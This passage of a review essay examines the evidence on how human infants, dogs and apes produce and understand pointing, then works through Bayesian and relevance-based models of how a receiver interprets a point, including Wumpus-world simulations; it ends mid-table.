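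Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2020) compared children with chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want; children help them with what they need*. When the helpers knew that the requested object would not work, only the children gave the partner what she needed. The children understood which object she wanted, but they also treated her request as evidence of a further purpose. A trained habit of handing over whatever someone indicates would have led them to give her the wrong object. But the children were well past infancy, so the result provides little evidence about what a one-year-old understands.

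### What the lean readings can explain

Infants seem to point to share their interest in an event, not just to get attention for themselves. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, had an adult respond to infants' points in several ways. Infants pointed on more trials, and tended to hold each point longer, when she looked back and forth between them and the event and showed interest in it than when she attended only to them. Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007), in *Pointing out new news, old news, and absent referents at 12 months of age*, varied both the adult's warmth and whether she was already watching the event. They concluded that infants point to tell people about things they have missed and to share feelings about things they have seen.

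Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010), in *Infants communicate in order to be understood*, arranged for an adult to misunderstand a child's request. Children of 18, 24 and 30 months corrected the misunderstanding even when they had got the object they wanted. A habit learned for getting objects should stop once the child has the object, so this is perhaps the most direct evidence against the view that toddlers care only about results. It does not show that twelve-month-olds would do the same.

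The idea that infants point to get information has better support. In Begus, Gliga and Southgate's *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn* (2014), 16-month-olds saw two unfamiliar objects at a time and pointed to one. The experimenter then showed them what to do with either that object or the other. Ten minutes later, the 16 infants in the first experiment copied 41% of the actions they had seen with objects they had pointed to, and 13% of the actions they had seen with the other objects. They had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely.

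Begus and colleagues then asked whether answering a point helps infants learn or ignoring it hinders them. They compared 17 infants who always saw the object they had pointed to with 17 who had no choice of object. The first group copied 26% of the actions (16) and the second group 12% (8), which suggests that answering helps. But these numbers are small, and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. Begus and colleagues also acknowledge that the infants may simply have wanted the object, which could explain the result because an infant who wants an object is probably interested in it and will learn more about it.

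An earlier experiment by Begus and Southgate, which the 2014 paper describes, is better evidence that infants point to get information. Sixteen-month-olds pointed to new objects less often for an adult who had misnamed familiar things, though they were just as willing to interact with her. Such infants seem to keep track of who knows what, so this account is simpler only in the motives it attributes to them. It also fits the search experiments poorly, because the infants had just watched the adult use the hole-puncher and she was the one who needed to know where it was.

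Rohlfing and colleagues put more weight on learning. They describe pointing as something that infants and caregivers shape together, for example over picture books, where adults respond when a 10-month-old points with a finger but not when the child points with its nose. Yupno parents might well respond to both, since Yupno people also point with their noses. Infants don't systematically check that someone is looking before they point until around 18 months, and researchers have trained infants to check. These findings are compatible with the rich reading of what older infants do. A child could learn through such routines that a finger directs attention, and later come to understand why people want their attention directed.

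The ages at which these abilities appear fit fairly well with the view that understanding develops gradually. At 12 months, infants already point more often to the object that an adult needs or has lost, which is hard to explain as a bid for attention or a request for a toy. The results hardest to explain by habit or association come from older infants, who change how they point and correct misunderstandings at 18 months, and take into account what an adult could fetch for herself at 21 months.

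Replication has been uneven. Laboratories in Germany, Japan and Hungary have supported the claim that infants point to inform, but mainly through new experiments instead of exact repetitions. Many of the other studies share authors with the Leipzig group, and their samples are often small. In *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) gathered failures to reproduce well-known findings on infants' grasp of false belief. Those findings came from different tasks, but the failures are a reason to be cautious about the swap experiment until another laboratory repeats it. Tauzin and colleagues also excluded 28 of the 76 infants they tested in that experiment, 27 of them for pointing on fewer than four trials.

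## Do other animals understand pointing?

At around 12 to 14 months, human infants can find a hidden toy by following an adult's point. Researchers have run similar tests on dogs, apes and many other animals, partly to learn whether only humans have this ability. Dogs usually do well, but chimpanzees have usually done badly, even though they are far more closely related to humans. Researchers still disagree about whether the difference reflects how the two species understand people or how experimenters have tested the animals.

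### The object-choice task

The standard test is the object-choice task, which usually goes like this:

1. The experimenter lets the animal see that there can be food under a cup.
2. She hides food under one of two cups, using a screen so that the animal can't see which.
3. She points at the cup with the food.
4. The animal chooses a cup by walking to it, touching it or reaching for it, and gets whatever is underneath.
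5. She repeats this several times, varying the side, and counts the correct choices.

An animal guessing between two cups will be right about half the time, or an average of 8 times in 16 trials. It would need at least 13 correct choices to score significantly above chance on a standard two-sided test. Because some animals can smell the food, experimenters also run trials without pointing or put food under both cups.

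A high score shows that the gesture influenced the animal's choice, but not how. A finger a few centimetres from a cup may simply draw the animal's eye there. The animal may have learned that food tends to turn up near human hands, or it may treat the point as an order to go somewhere. Or it may understand that the person is telling it where the food is. A low score is just as hard to interpret. The animal may not have been watching, or it may have followed the point to the cup but had no interest in the cup.

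Understanding pointing can therefore involve three separate abilities: following a line from the gesture to an object, working out what the person wants, and assuming that the person means to help. An animal can pass the standard task just by following the line. If it reasons about why someone is pointing at an upturned cup, it also needs to think that she might be helping it.

Animals other than dogs have also succeeded in pointing tests. *Seeing the Experimenter Influences the Response to Pointing Cues in Long-Tailed Macaques* lists goats, horses, dolphins, fur seals and wolves among the domesticated or highly trained animals that have done well, and describes the results from nonhuman primates as more complicated.

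### Fetching what a person wants

Chimpanzees may fail the standard task because they think the gesture refers to the cup itself, or because they don't expect anyone to give food away. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) tried to remove both difficulties by having the experimenter point at a visible object that she wanted for herself.

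Researchers tested 20 chimpanzees, from Leipzig Zoo and a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and 32 pet dogs. Two everyday objects, such as a sponge and a leather case, lay more than a metre apart where the animal could reach them and the experimenter couldn't. Once the animal was paying attention to her, she pointed at one object from about 2.4 m away, looked back and forth between it and the animal, and said "Give it to me!" in a stern voice. If the animal brought her that object, she gave it some food. If it took the other one, she acted frustrated and discarded the food. Each animal had 16 trials.

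The chimpanzees chose the right object 8.15 times on average, about what guessing would give, and none of them beat chance individually. The dogs averaged 11.16. On the first trial, before the rewards could have taught them anything, 24 of the 32 dogs chose correctly, compared with 9 of the 20 chimpanzees. But only nine dogs beat chance individually, and another 41 had dropped out because they wouldn't fetch the objects or lost interest.

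The chimpanzees understood the exchange, since they handed over the object they had chosen about 96% of the time, but they didn't use the point to choose it. This is surprising because chimpanzees readily follow a person's gaze to things some distance away. Kirchhofer and colleagues suggest that gaze-following is a way of exploiting others, because it works even on someone who doesn't know she is being watched. Understanding a point takes two further steps, in an account they take from Tomasello. The receiver has to recognise what the signaller wants him to attend to, and then work out why. They think the chimpanzees either failed at the first step or saw what the person was pointing at but didn't connect it with getting food.

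The dogs may not have managed both steps. Kirchhofer and colleagues mention the hypothesis that dogs interpret human communication as commands about what to do and where to go. A dog that goes where the arm points and picks up what it finds there would bring back the right object without considering what the experimenter wanted.

### Do dogs notice whether a point is meant for them?

Thomas and Kirby (2018), in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, say that dogs are acutely aware of when people mean to communicate, and link this awareness to domestication. If they are right, dogs should respond more to pointing when it comes with ostensive cues, such as eye contact or the dog's name. The ManyDogs project, an international consortium of dog researchers, tested this prediction on an unusually large scale.

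*Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) reports that twenty sites in eight countries tested 704 dogs with the same protocol. The sites obtained complete behavioural data from 455 dogs, and 235 of the others didn't finish. The dogs first practised by watching food go under a cup, and went on to the main test only once they had picked the right cup in four out of six consecutive trials. They then had eight trials with ostension and eight without, in an order that varied between dogs.

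In the ostensive trials, the experimenter looked at the dog, called its name and said "look!", and then pointed. In the other trials, she looked at the floor and cleared her throat before making the same gesture. In both, she reached across her body to point and lowered her arm after two seconds, so the dog had to remember where she had pointed. Afterwards, she ran some trials without pointing, to check whether the dogs could find the food by smell.

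*ManyDogs 1* (2023) found that dogs chose the correct cup more often than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between them. The dogs followed the points less often than dogs in earlier studies, which the paper linked to the style of pointing.

This result counts against the idea that dogs need to be addressed before they will follow a point. Espinosa and colleagues had said in advance that such a result would suggest that dogs follow points indiscriminately, perhaps because they have learned to associate pointing arms with rewards. One-year-old infants, by contrast, ignored an extended finger when the adult held it absent-mindedly.

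However, the experimenter who looked at the floor had still held up food for the dog to notice, cleared her throat and made a deliberate gesture towards a cup, so a dog could reasonably take the gesture as meant for it. A finger extended absent-mindedly, as in the other test, gives much clearer evidence that nobody is communicating. The result therefore leaves open whether dogs recognise communicative intent, but following a point can no longer serve as evidence that they do.

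### Cages, distances and upbringing

For safety, experimenters usually test apes through a cage or a transparent panel, while dogs walk about freely. Kirchhofer and colleagues checked whether this mattered by putting a barrier between the experimenter and half of the dogs. Those dogs averaged 10.13 correct choices, against 12.18 for the rest. The chimpanzees, which always had a barrier, averaged 8.15, so the fair comparison is with the dogs that also had one. That difference is still statistically significant, but only half as large as the gap between the chimpanzees and the dogs without a barrier.

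In *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* (2019), Hannah Clark and David Leavens at the University of Sussex report two experiments that tested dogs from inside a child's playpen. In one, the same dogs did the task both inside and outside the playpen. Being inside didn't affect how well they used the point, but they more often made no choice there. In the other, which used separate groups of dogs, those in the playpen did no better than chance and again often made no choice.

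Ape and dog experiments also differ in distance. Apes have mostly sat at a small table with both cups in front of them, while dogs have mostly had to walk to cups on the floor. In an earlier experiment by Mulcahy and Call, 19 apes did better when the cups were 250 cm apart than when they were 60 cm apart. Food right in front of an ape may distract it from the pointing hand, and a longer trip may give it more reason to pay attention. Kirchhofer and colleagues propose instead that the wider layout makes the point easier to interpret, because an ape that only registers "left" will come across the left cup without having to choose between two cups in view.

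Clark and Leavens (2021), in *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) on two versions*, tested 24 pet dogs with the cups spaced as in Mulcahy and Call's study. Half the dogs were in a playpen. The dogs outside it chose correctly about 70% of the time whether the cups were close together or far apart. The dogs inside chose correctly on at least three-quarters of trials when the cups were close together but only 46% when they were far apart, whereas Mulcahy and Call's apes had done better with the cups far apart.

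That 46% is misleading because the dogs in the playpen made no choice on 42% of the trials with distant cups, and Clark and Leavens scored these as failures. Going by their individual scores, those dogs were correct on 22 of the 28 trials where they did choose. They seem to have understood the pointing but often not bothered to act on it, perhaps because the food looked out of reach. But each dog had only four trials in each layout, and because there was food under both cups, a dog could sometimes get a reward for choosing wrongly. Even so, when trials without a choice count as failures, an animal that often gives up can get the same score as one that guesses.

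The chimpanzees' upbringing might explain why they failed to fetch the right object. Giving up can't, because they nearly always fetched something. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that comparisons between apes and children have mostly used apes from institutions, which had little early experience of people handing things over or pointing them out, while the children had such experience every day. Clark and Leavens cite several studies in which apes raised with rich human contact followed points better than other apes, including one in which they did about as well as children of two and a half. Similarly, dogs from kennels and shelters do worse than pets.

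Kirchhofer and colleagues found no difference between chimpanzees raised by humans and those raised by their mothers, or between requests from a keeper and from a stranger. This only partly tests the effect of human upbringing, because the nursery-raised chimpanzees at Leipzig had plenty of contact with people but had not grown up in a human household or been taught to communicate in human ways.

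A reply to the fetching study, *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, collects cases of apes that had such an upbringing. Gua, an infant chimpanzee, closed doors and fetched objects when people pointed and told her to. Kanzi, a bonobo, carried out spoken requests such as "Put the mushrooms in the cabinet." The reply argues that it would be extraordinary if a species could grasp what a spoken request refers to but not what a point refers to. These cases show that some apes can learn to understand such requests, but not that they can do so without years among people, which is also how most children learn.

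Newer work suggests that even ordinary differences in how the experimenter points can matter. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) gave nine chimpanzees a hidden-food task. The chimpanzees used the point successfully when the experimenter also called their names and made the sounds chimpanzees make about food. They failed in a closely matched condition without the sounds.

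The sounds presumably didn't tell the chimpanzees where to search, so the chimpanzees must have got that from the point. Melis and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. But the chimpanzees in the fetching study were already looking at the experimenter when she began to ask, and she spoke to them as she pointed. Food calls may instead have helped by making it obvious that the message was about food. The chimpanzees heard names and food calls together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations, and the sample of nine is small. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that chimpanzees cannot use a helpful point.

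### How captive apes ask for things

Apes in captivity often gesture to get food from people, which gives researchers another way to find out what they understand. Genty, Neumann and Zuberbühler (2015), in *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient familiarity*, studied ten bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A person held up a banana and waited for the bonobo to request it. In one condition, he then kept facing the bonobo for a minute, and it made a median of ten silent signals, such as holding out a hand. In another, he turned his back with the banana still in view, and the median fell to three.

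In other trials, the person handed over a whole banana, half a banana or some unwanted corn. The bonobos stopped signalling once they had the whole banana. Overall, they repeated their usual request more with their keeper and tried more new signals with a stranger. Two-year-old children do something similar when an adult misunderstands them. Genty and colleagues suggest that bonobos may take into account the history they share with a person, which would be a simple form of common ground. However, the same villager played the stranger throughout, so the bonobos may have been reacting to something about him.

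*Differences in the Nonverbal Requests of Great Apes and Human Infants* (Van der Goot, Tomasello and Liszkowski, 2014) found that apes tended to move as close as they could to a desired object before gesturing, while infants usually pointed from a distance. An ape's gesture may therefore be closer to an unfinished reach than to a point. But an ape that has spent its life asking for food through a fence has good reason to go to the part nearest the food, whatever it understands about pointing.

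### Bonobos and a human who doesn't know

If an ape points only because it wants food, it should point as much when the person knows where the food is as when they don't. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested this with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco.

Each bonobo sat opposite a man at a table with three upside-down cups and watched a second experimenter hide food under one. In a familiarisation phase, the man also watched and then revealed the food either at once or after five seconds. The bonobo got the food without having to do anything, so it learned that the man would help when he could.

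In the test, the second experimenter put a barrier between the man and the cups while she hid the food. On half of the critical trials the barrier had a window the man could see through, and on the other half it was solid. After she removed the barrier, the man looked over the cups for ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind, mixed with further familiarisation trials.

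The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the man hadn't seen the hiding. Their odds of pointing were about 0.3 times as high when he had seen it. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. Nyota also took part in a control test and pointed more for a man who hadn't seen the hiding than when nobody was there, so at least Nyota's pointing was more than a futile reach for the cup.

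Tibor Tauzin, who led the experiments on infants who point around an obstacle, thinks simple learning could explain this. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025), he argues that familiarisation taught the bonobos that they needn't point. Trials with the window looked much like familiarisation, so the bonobos went on doing little. Trials with the solid barrier looked different, so they may have fallen back on an old habit of pointing at food. The rewards during the test would have encouraged that habit, because a man who guesses among three cups finds the food only a third of the time. Tauzin adds that when he and his colleagues gave apes an unfamiliar problem that required them to change how they pointed, the apes could do so but didn't adjust to what the person knew.

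In their original paper, Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned over the course of the test, which counts against the idea that the test's own rewards produced the difference. This doesn't rule out habits that the bonobos brought with them or acquired during familiarisation. The window trials differed from familiarisation in having a barrier, a longer wait and a man asking where the food was, but in both the bonobo could see the man watching. A bonobo could have learned that food comes when the man watches, and pointed whenever he didn't. To test this, an experimenter could make the man ignorant in a way the bonobos hadn't met, for instance by letting him watch and then moving the food after he had left.

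Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, argue that a bonobo could point after the solid barrier blocked the man's view without thinking of him as ignorant. It might simply have no expectation about what he would do. They give the example of a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window and points to a key outside. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but points because it might help. Royka and Santos propose testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when such a person finds food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

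In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) say they think the bonobos probably predicted that the man was unlikely to find the food, and they cite other studies in which apes seemed to track beliefs. But they agree that their experiment alone can't exclude the alternative, and they endorse the proposed tests. Krupenye told *Scientific American* that it remains unclear whether the bonobos know that pointing changes what someone thinks.

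All three readings accept that the bonobos pointed more when the man had not watched the hiding, but they disagree about how the bonobos understood the situation. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to other bonobos. At the time of the study, the three bonobos lived at a research centre whose apes, according to *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, regularly take part in cognitive tests. Kanzi also grew up among people and, according to *Animals as Communication Partners*, learned to communicate with graphic symbols by watching others use them.

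### People reading ape gestures

People can interpret some ape gestures without training. In *Towards a great ape dictionary* (2023), Graham and Hobaiter showed 5,656 people online short videos of ten common chimpanzee and bonobo gestures and asked them to pick each gesture's meaning from a list. Participants were right about half the time, roughly twice as often as if they had guessed. A description of the situation helped only slightly. Humans may have inherited an understanding of these gestures from an ancestor they share with other apes, or they may work out the meanings using more general abilities.

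People can notice a resemblance between a gesture and the action it asks for. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* (2026) describes the long-standing view that researchers see such resemblances but apes do not. On that view, a person could guess what an ape means from a resemblance that apes don't use to communicate with each other. Choosing a meaning from a list is also easier than interpreting a gesture without one, as a receiver normally has to.

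### What each species has been shown to do

| Species | Following a line | Reading a want | Assuming helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Yes, though less reliably when the point is brief or there is a barrier | They fetch what a person points at, but may only be obeying a direction | Not shown, since associating points with food would be enough |
| Chimpanzees | Yes for gaze. For points, it depends on the task and on what accompanies the gesture | They see that a person wants something, but didn't use her point to tell what | Disputed |
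| Bonobos | They point accurately, but have had fewer tests as receivers | Kanzi carried out many spoken requests | Three bonobos mostly left a man to find food he had seen hidden, after learning that he would give it to them |

The results for chimpanzees fit badly with the theory that they fail pointing tasks because they don't expect help. The theory does explain why, as Kirchhofer and colleagues note, chimpanzees may do better in competitive settings or when a gesture indicates which cup not to take. But in the fetching task, chimpanzees didn't need to assume that the experimenter was being generous, and they still failed. In Melis and colleagues' experiment, they succeeded when the food was hidden, where that assumption should matter most.

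## How can a receiver compute what an ambiguous point means?

The young hunter in Jiang and colleagues' story had already seen the broken branch when his experienced companion pointed to it, but the gesture still gave him good reason to change his mind. We can work out how much he should change it.

Suppose that before she points, he thinks there is a 5% chance that prey is nearby. He can wait quietly or walk on. Waiting is worth 10 points if there is prey and −1 if there isn't, because he wastes part of the afternoon. Walking on is worth 0 either way.

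### Acting on a belief

In models of this kind, a belief is a probability distribution, which lists every way the world might be and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The young hunter's list is short: 0.05 for prey and 0.95 for no prey. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. For waiting, it is:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.45

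He walks on because walking on is worth more than waiting. The two would be worth the same if the probability of prey were 1 in 11, or about 0.09.

Now suppose he hears a twig snap, which he would expect to hear 80% of the time with prey nearby and 20% without. To update his belief using Bayes' rule, he multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The results before rescaling are 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for prey and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for no prey, so the probability of prey is now 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.17. Waiting is worth 0.91, and he should stay.

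People don't always choose the best option, especially when the options are close. Modellers often allow for this with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an action proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where α is the chooser's sensitivity to the payoffs. When α is 0, the choice is random, and when α is very high, the chooser nearly always takes the best option. Before the twig snapped, a hunter with an α of 1 would have waited 39% of the time, even though walking on was better.

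A real hunt involves a series of choices, which is usually modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The modeller lists the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, how each action changes the state, and what reward it brings. She also lists the observations the agent might make and how likely each one is in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state directly, so it updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every observation and tries to maximise its total reward over time. Gathering information can therefore be sensible even when it brings no immediate reward. For example, the young hunter might spend ten minutes looking for tracks.

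Q(b, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it holds belief b and takes action a. When the agent has only one choice to make, as in the branch example, Q is the expected utility.

In a POMDP, a companion's point is an observation like any other. A hunter who reasons only this way treats the broken branch his companion points to as something the forest produced, and he already took it into account when he first saw it.

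### Asking what else she could have signalled

The rational speech act (RSA) model takes into account that somebody chose the signal. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 for games in which a speaker uses a word to pick out an object. In *A Relevance-based Decision-making Model of Human Sparse, Overloaded, and Indirect Communication*, Jiang (2024) works through a game with a green square, a green circle and a blue circle, in which the speaker can say "green", "blue", "square" or "circle".

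Suppose she says "green". A literal listener, who considers only what the word means, will think the two green shapes equally likely. A more thoughtful listener will notice that if she had meant the green square, she could have said "square", which fits nothing else. In the model, she chooses words in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then give to the shape she means. For the green square, that probability is 1 after "square" and 1/2 after "green", so she would say "green" a third of the time. For the green circle, "green" and "circle" work equally well, so she would say "green" half the time. By Bayes' rule, the thoughtful listener gives the green circle a probability of 3/5 and the green square 2/5.

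This is a softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1, where a word's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the right shape.

RSA doesn't transfer directly to pointing, because it starts from what words literally mean and an outstretched finger has hardly any literal meaning. It also rewards the speaker for giving the listener a true belief, whether or not the listener can use it. In the forest example, it would reward telling him that the branch is birch as much as warning him about the prey.

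### Relevance as a difference in what he does

Jiang and colleagues kept RSA's pattern of reasoning but changed what the signaller is trying to achieve. She points if that would lead the receiver to act better, judging by what she knows. She reasons as follows:

1. She uses his belief to predict what he will do if she stays silent.
2. She uses her own belief to work out how well that will turn out.
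3. She predicts what he would do if she pointed, and judges that by her own belief too.
4. She compares the two, and points if pointing comes out ahead.

Jiang, expanding on a paper that the group published in 2022, defines the relevance of what she knows as:

Relevance = max Q(b_sig, a) − Q(b_sig, a_rec)

Here b_sig is the signaller's belief, a_rec is the action the receiver would choose based on his own belief, and the maximum is over all the actions open to him. Relevance is therefore the difference in value between his best action and the one he is about to take, both judged by the signaller's belief. If there is prey, waiting is worth 10 and walking on, which he is about to do, is worth 0, so the relevance is 10. If there is no prey, he is already about to take the best action, so the relevance is 0.

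Relevance can't be negative, because no action beats the best one. A particular signal can still do harm if it leads him to do something worse. The value of a signal is:

Value of signal = Q(b_sig, a_after) − Q(b_sig, a_rec)

where a_after is what he would do after receiving it. If there is no prey and her point makes him wait, its value is −1.

The 2021 paper called much the same quantity the "Smithian value of information", after Adam Smith. Jiang and colleagues attribute to David Hume the view that empathising with a friend means taking on the friend's feelings. For Smith, it means imagining yourself in the friend's situation while keeping your own knowledge. In their example, a friend who sings badly can't wait to perform in a talent show. On Hume's view you would share his excitement, and on Smith's you would dread the performance for him. Three-year-olds who are asked for a cracked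 cup and hand over an intact one seem to be helping in Smith's way.

The branch example shows why the signaller needs both beliefs. The table gives the value of making him wait when there is prey, depending on whose belief she uses at each step.

| Belief used to predict his action | Belief used to judge it | Value of pointing |
|---|---|---|
| His | Hers | 10 |
| His | His, before the point | −0.45 |
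| Hers | Hers | 0 |

In the second row, she sees the choice as he does and concludes that waiting would waste his time. In the third, she forgets that he doesn't know what she knows, so she expects him to wait without being told. A signaller has a reason to point only if she predicts the receiver's action from his belief and judges that action by her own.

The formula also accounts for how context changes a point's meaning. If the two were camping, the same point could mean that the branch would make good firewood, and on a hike it could mean that the branch would make a good walking stick. The payoffs differ, so different facts about the branch would improve what he does. In another of Jiang's examples, an adult points to a dress. A child is unlikely to understand this as information about polyester, because the fabric won't affect what the child does, but a fashion designer might.

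Sometimes the receiver knows the facts but is unsure what the signaller wants, like the waiter who can see that the glass is empty. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a related model for this case. The signaller considers how a signal would change the goals that the two appear to share, and what the receiver would then do. She values each action he might take by the goal that only she knows, multiplies that value by the probability that he takes the action, and adds up the results. Suppose that pointing at the glass would make the waiter refill it 70% of the time, which is worth 10 to the customer, and take it away 30% of the time, which is worth −2. Pointing is then worth 6.4. If miming a drink would raise the chance of a refill to 95%, it would be worth 9.4, so she should mime.

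### Why bad news can be worth telling

Judging by the signaller's belief also solves what Jiang calls the bad news paradox. Suppose the young hunter is 90% sure that there is a deer in front of him. Shooting is worth 10 if he is right and −5 if he wastes an arrow, so he expects 8.5 from shooting. His companion knows that there is no deer. If she tells him, he will lower his bow and expect 0.

The news lowers his expected score by 8.5 points. A helper who aimed to raise his expectations would let him shoot, and would never tell anyone bad news. But she believes the shot was worth −5 all along and lowering the bow is worth 0, so by her belief telling him is worth 5.

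The paradox arises because the first calculation scores the shot using his old belief and lowering the bow using his new one. People don't normally judge information like that, even when nobody else is involved. A driver who learns that a bridge is closed doesn't think the news has deprived him of a quick journey, because he now knows it was never going to be quick. The relevance formula scores both actions using the signaller's belief. If the young hunter comes to believe what she believes, he will agree that the news was worth having.

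### The broken branch, worked through

The receiver has to reason backwards from the gesture to the signaller's reason for making it. He doesn't know whether there is prey, but he can work out how likely she would have been to point in each case. Suppose he would wait if she pointed and walk on if she stayed silent, and she chooses between pointing and silence by the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 1. Silence changes nothing, so it is worth 0.

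If there is prey, pointing is worth 10, and she points with probability e^10 ÷ (e^10 + 1), which is almost 1. If there is no prey, pointing is worth −1, and she points with probability e^−1 ÷ (e^−1 + 1), or about 0.27. He then applies Bayes' rule, just as he did with the twig:

- Prey: 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.050
- No prey: 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.255
- Probability of prey after the point: 0.050 ÷ 0.305 = 0.16

Waiting is now worth 0.80, so he waits. He has learned almost as much from the point as he would have from the snapping twig. He knows about twigs from experience with animals, but he works out the probabilities for the point by thinking about why she would make it.

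How far his belief should move depends on how carefully she chooses when to point:

| Her sensitivity | Chance she points when there is no prey | His belief in prey after a point | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (she points at random) | 50% | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.31 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.53 | 4.79 |

Doubling all the payoffs would affect his belief in the same way as doubling her sensitivity, so the exact figures mean little until somebody has fitted the model to real choices. The general pattern is more useful. A point can overturn his confident belief if the person pointing rarely wastes his time, but he learns nothing from it if that person points at everything.

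Effort matters for the same reason. If pointing took her 1 point of effort, his belief would rise to 0.31 even with a sensitivity of 1, because she would point less often without good reason. Jiang and colleagues include an effort term in their equations but set it to zero, since pointing takes so little effort.

Relevance also has a simple geometrical form, which Jiang derives for POMDPs in general. On a graph of expected utility against the probability of prey, walking on is a flat line at 0, and waiting is a line that rises from −1 to 10, crossing the flat line at about 0.09. The higher line at each belief shows the best expected utility available. The young hunter's belief is 0.05, where the flat line is higher, so he walks on. The relevance is the gap between his line and the higher line, measured at the signaller's belief. If she knows there is prey, her belief is 1 and the gap is 10.

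The graph also shows that she doesn't have to know his belief exactly, because he will walk on whether he puts the chance of prey at 1% or 8%. Jiang gives this as one reply to the objection that nobody knows another person's beliefs to two decimal places. A rough estimate is usually enough to predict what someone will do, unless he is close to the point where he would change his mind.

### Where the reasoning starts

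The calculation assumed that a point would make him wait, and the result is consistent with that, because a belief of 0.16 is above the break-even value of 0.09. The opposite assumption is also self-consistent. If she expects him to ignore her pointing, then pointing and silence are worth the same to her, so she points at random. A random point gives him no information, so he is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and two perfectly rational hunters could remain in it.

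RSA avoids the problem by starting with a listener who takes words literally. The 2021 model by Jiang and colleagues similarly starts with a receiver who treats whatever the signaller points to as if he had observed it a second time. In the branch example, counting the branch twice would make him wait if broken branches were at least 1.9 times as likely with prey around as without. Counting the same branch twice is a mistake, but this receiver is only a starting point. The signaller works out when pointing would help him, and a more sophisticated receiver then reasons about her choice.

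Some signals, such as the shout of "Ahh!" and the glance that Jiang mentions, give the receiver nothing to observe twice. The later version of the model therefore starts from how much the signal could help, whether or not it has a literal meaning. This is close to Wilson and Sperber's idea that anyone who openly demands attention leads the receiver to presume she has something worth his while. In both the model and their theory, that presumption is an assumption about how people communicate and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

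In principle, the reasoning could go on forever, with her thinking about what he thinks about what she thinks. In the branch example, another round makes no difference because he waits at a belief of 0.16 just as he would if he were certain. Pointing is therefore still worth 10 to her if there is prey and −1 if there isn't. Jiang reports that one level of this reasoning was also enough for near-optimal results in simulations.

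### Hunting the Wumpus

The simulations use the Wumpus world, a classic problem from artificial intelligence in which a hunter has to locate a monster by its smell. Jiang and colleagues added a guide who can see everything but can only point. The 2021 version has these rules:

- The hunter starts in the corner tile of a small grid and can also visit the tile above it and the tile to its right.
- The Wumpus sits in one of the three tiles on the diagonal just beyond these.
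- A hunter next to the Wumpus smells a stench 85% of the time. Anywhere else, he smells one 15% of the time by mistake.
- He has one arrow, which he can shoot up or to the right. A hit earns 100 points, a miss costs 100, and the game ends.
- After he smells a stench, the guide chooses whether to point to it. She can't tell him what to do about it.

Suppose the hunter moves up and smells a stench. He is now next to two of the three tiles where the Wumpus could be. By Bayes' rule, there is a 46% chance that it is in each of those two tiles and an 8% chance that it is in the far one. If he shoots now, he will lose about 8 points on average. A second stench in the same place would change the probabilities to 49%, 49% and 2%. He would be more certain that the smell was genuine, but he still couldn't tell which of the two nearby tiles to shoot at.

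The experiment compared three hunters. The first ignored the guide and used a POMDP with only what he could smell himself. The second used the same POMDP but received the stench as an additional observation whenever the guide pointed. The third reasoned about relevance, asking in which situations a point would have helped him. He also learned from the guide's silence, because a guide who could have helped by pointing would probably have done so.

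The penalty for moving one step was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 points, and each hunter played 100 games at each penalty. Jiang and colleagues expected pointing to help most when the penalty was moderate. If it is very small, the hunter will explore thoroughly anyway, and if it is very large, he will shoot in a hurry whatever the guide does.

The later simulations in Jiang's dissertation always deducted 5 points a step and varied the accuracy of the hunter's senses from 70% to 100% in increments of five percentage points. In the first, the Wumpus could be in any of six tiles on a three-by-three grid, and the hunter lost 100 points for walking into it. The second used a smaller board with a gold bar as well as a Wumpus. Picking up the gold earned 100 points, and its glitter could be detected in neighbouring tiles. Because the hunter could notice a glitter and a stench in the same tile, he had to work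 out which one the guide was pointing at. Each hunter again played 100 games in each condition.

The hunter who reasoned about relevance earned the most overall in all three simulations. In the table, F compares variation between conditions with variation within them, and p is below 0.001 unless stated otherwise.

| | 2021 | Later, Wumpus only | Later, with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Cost of moving | Accuracy of smell | Accuracy of smell and glitter |
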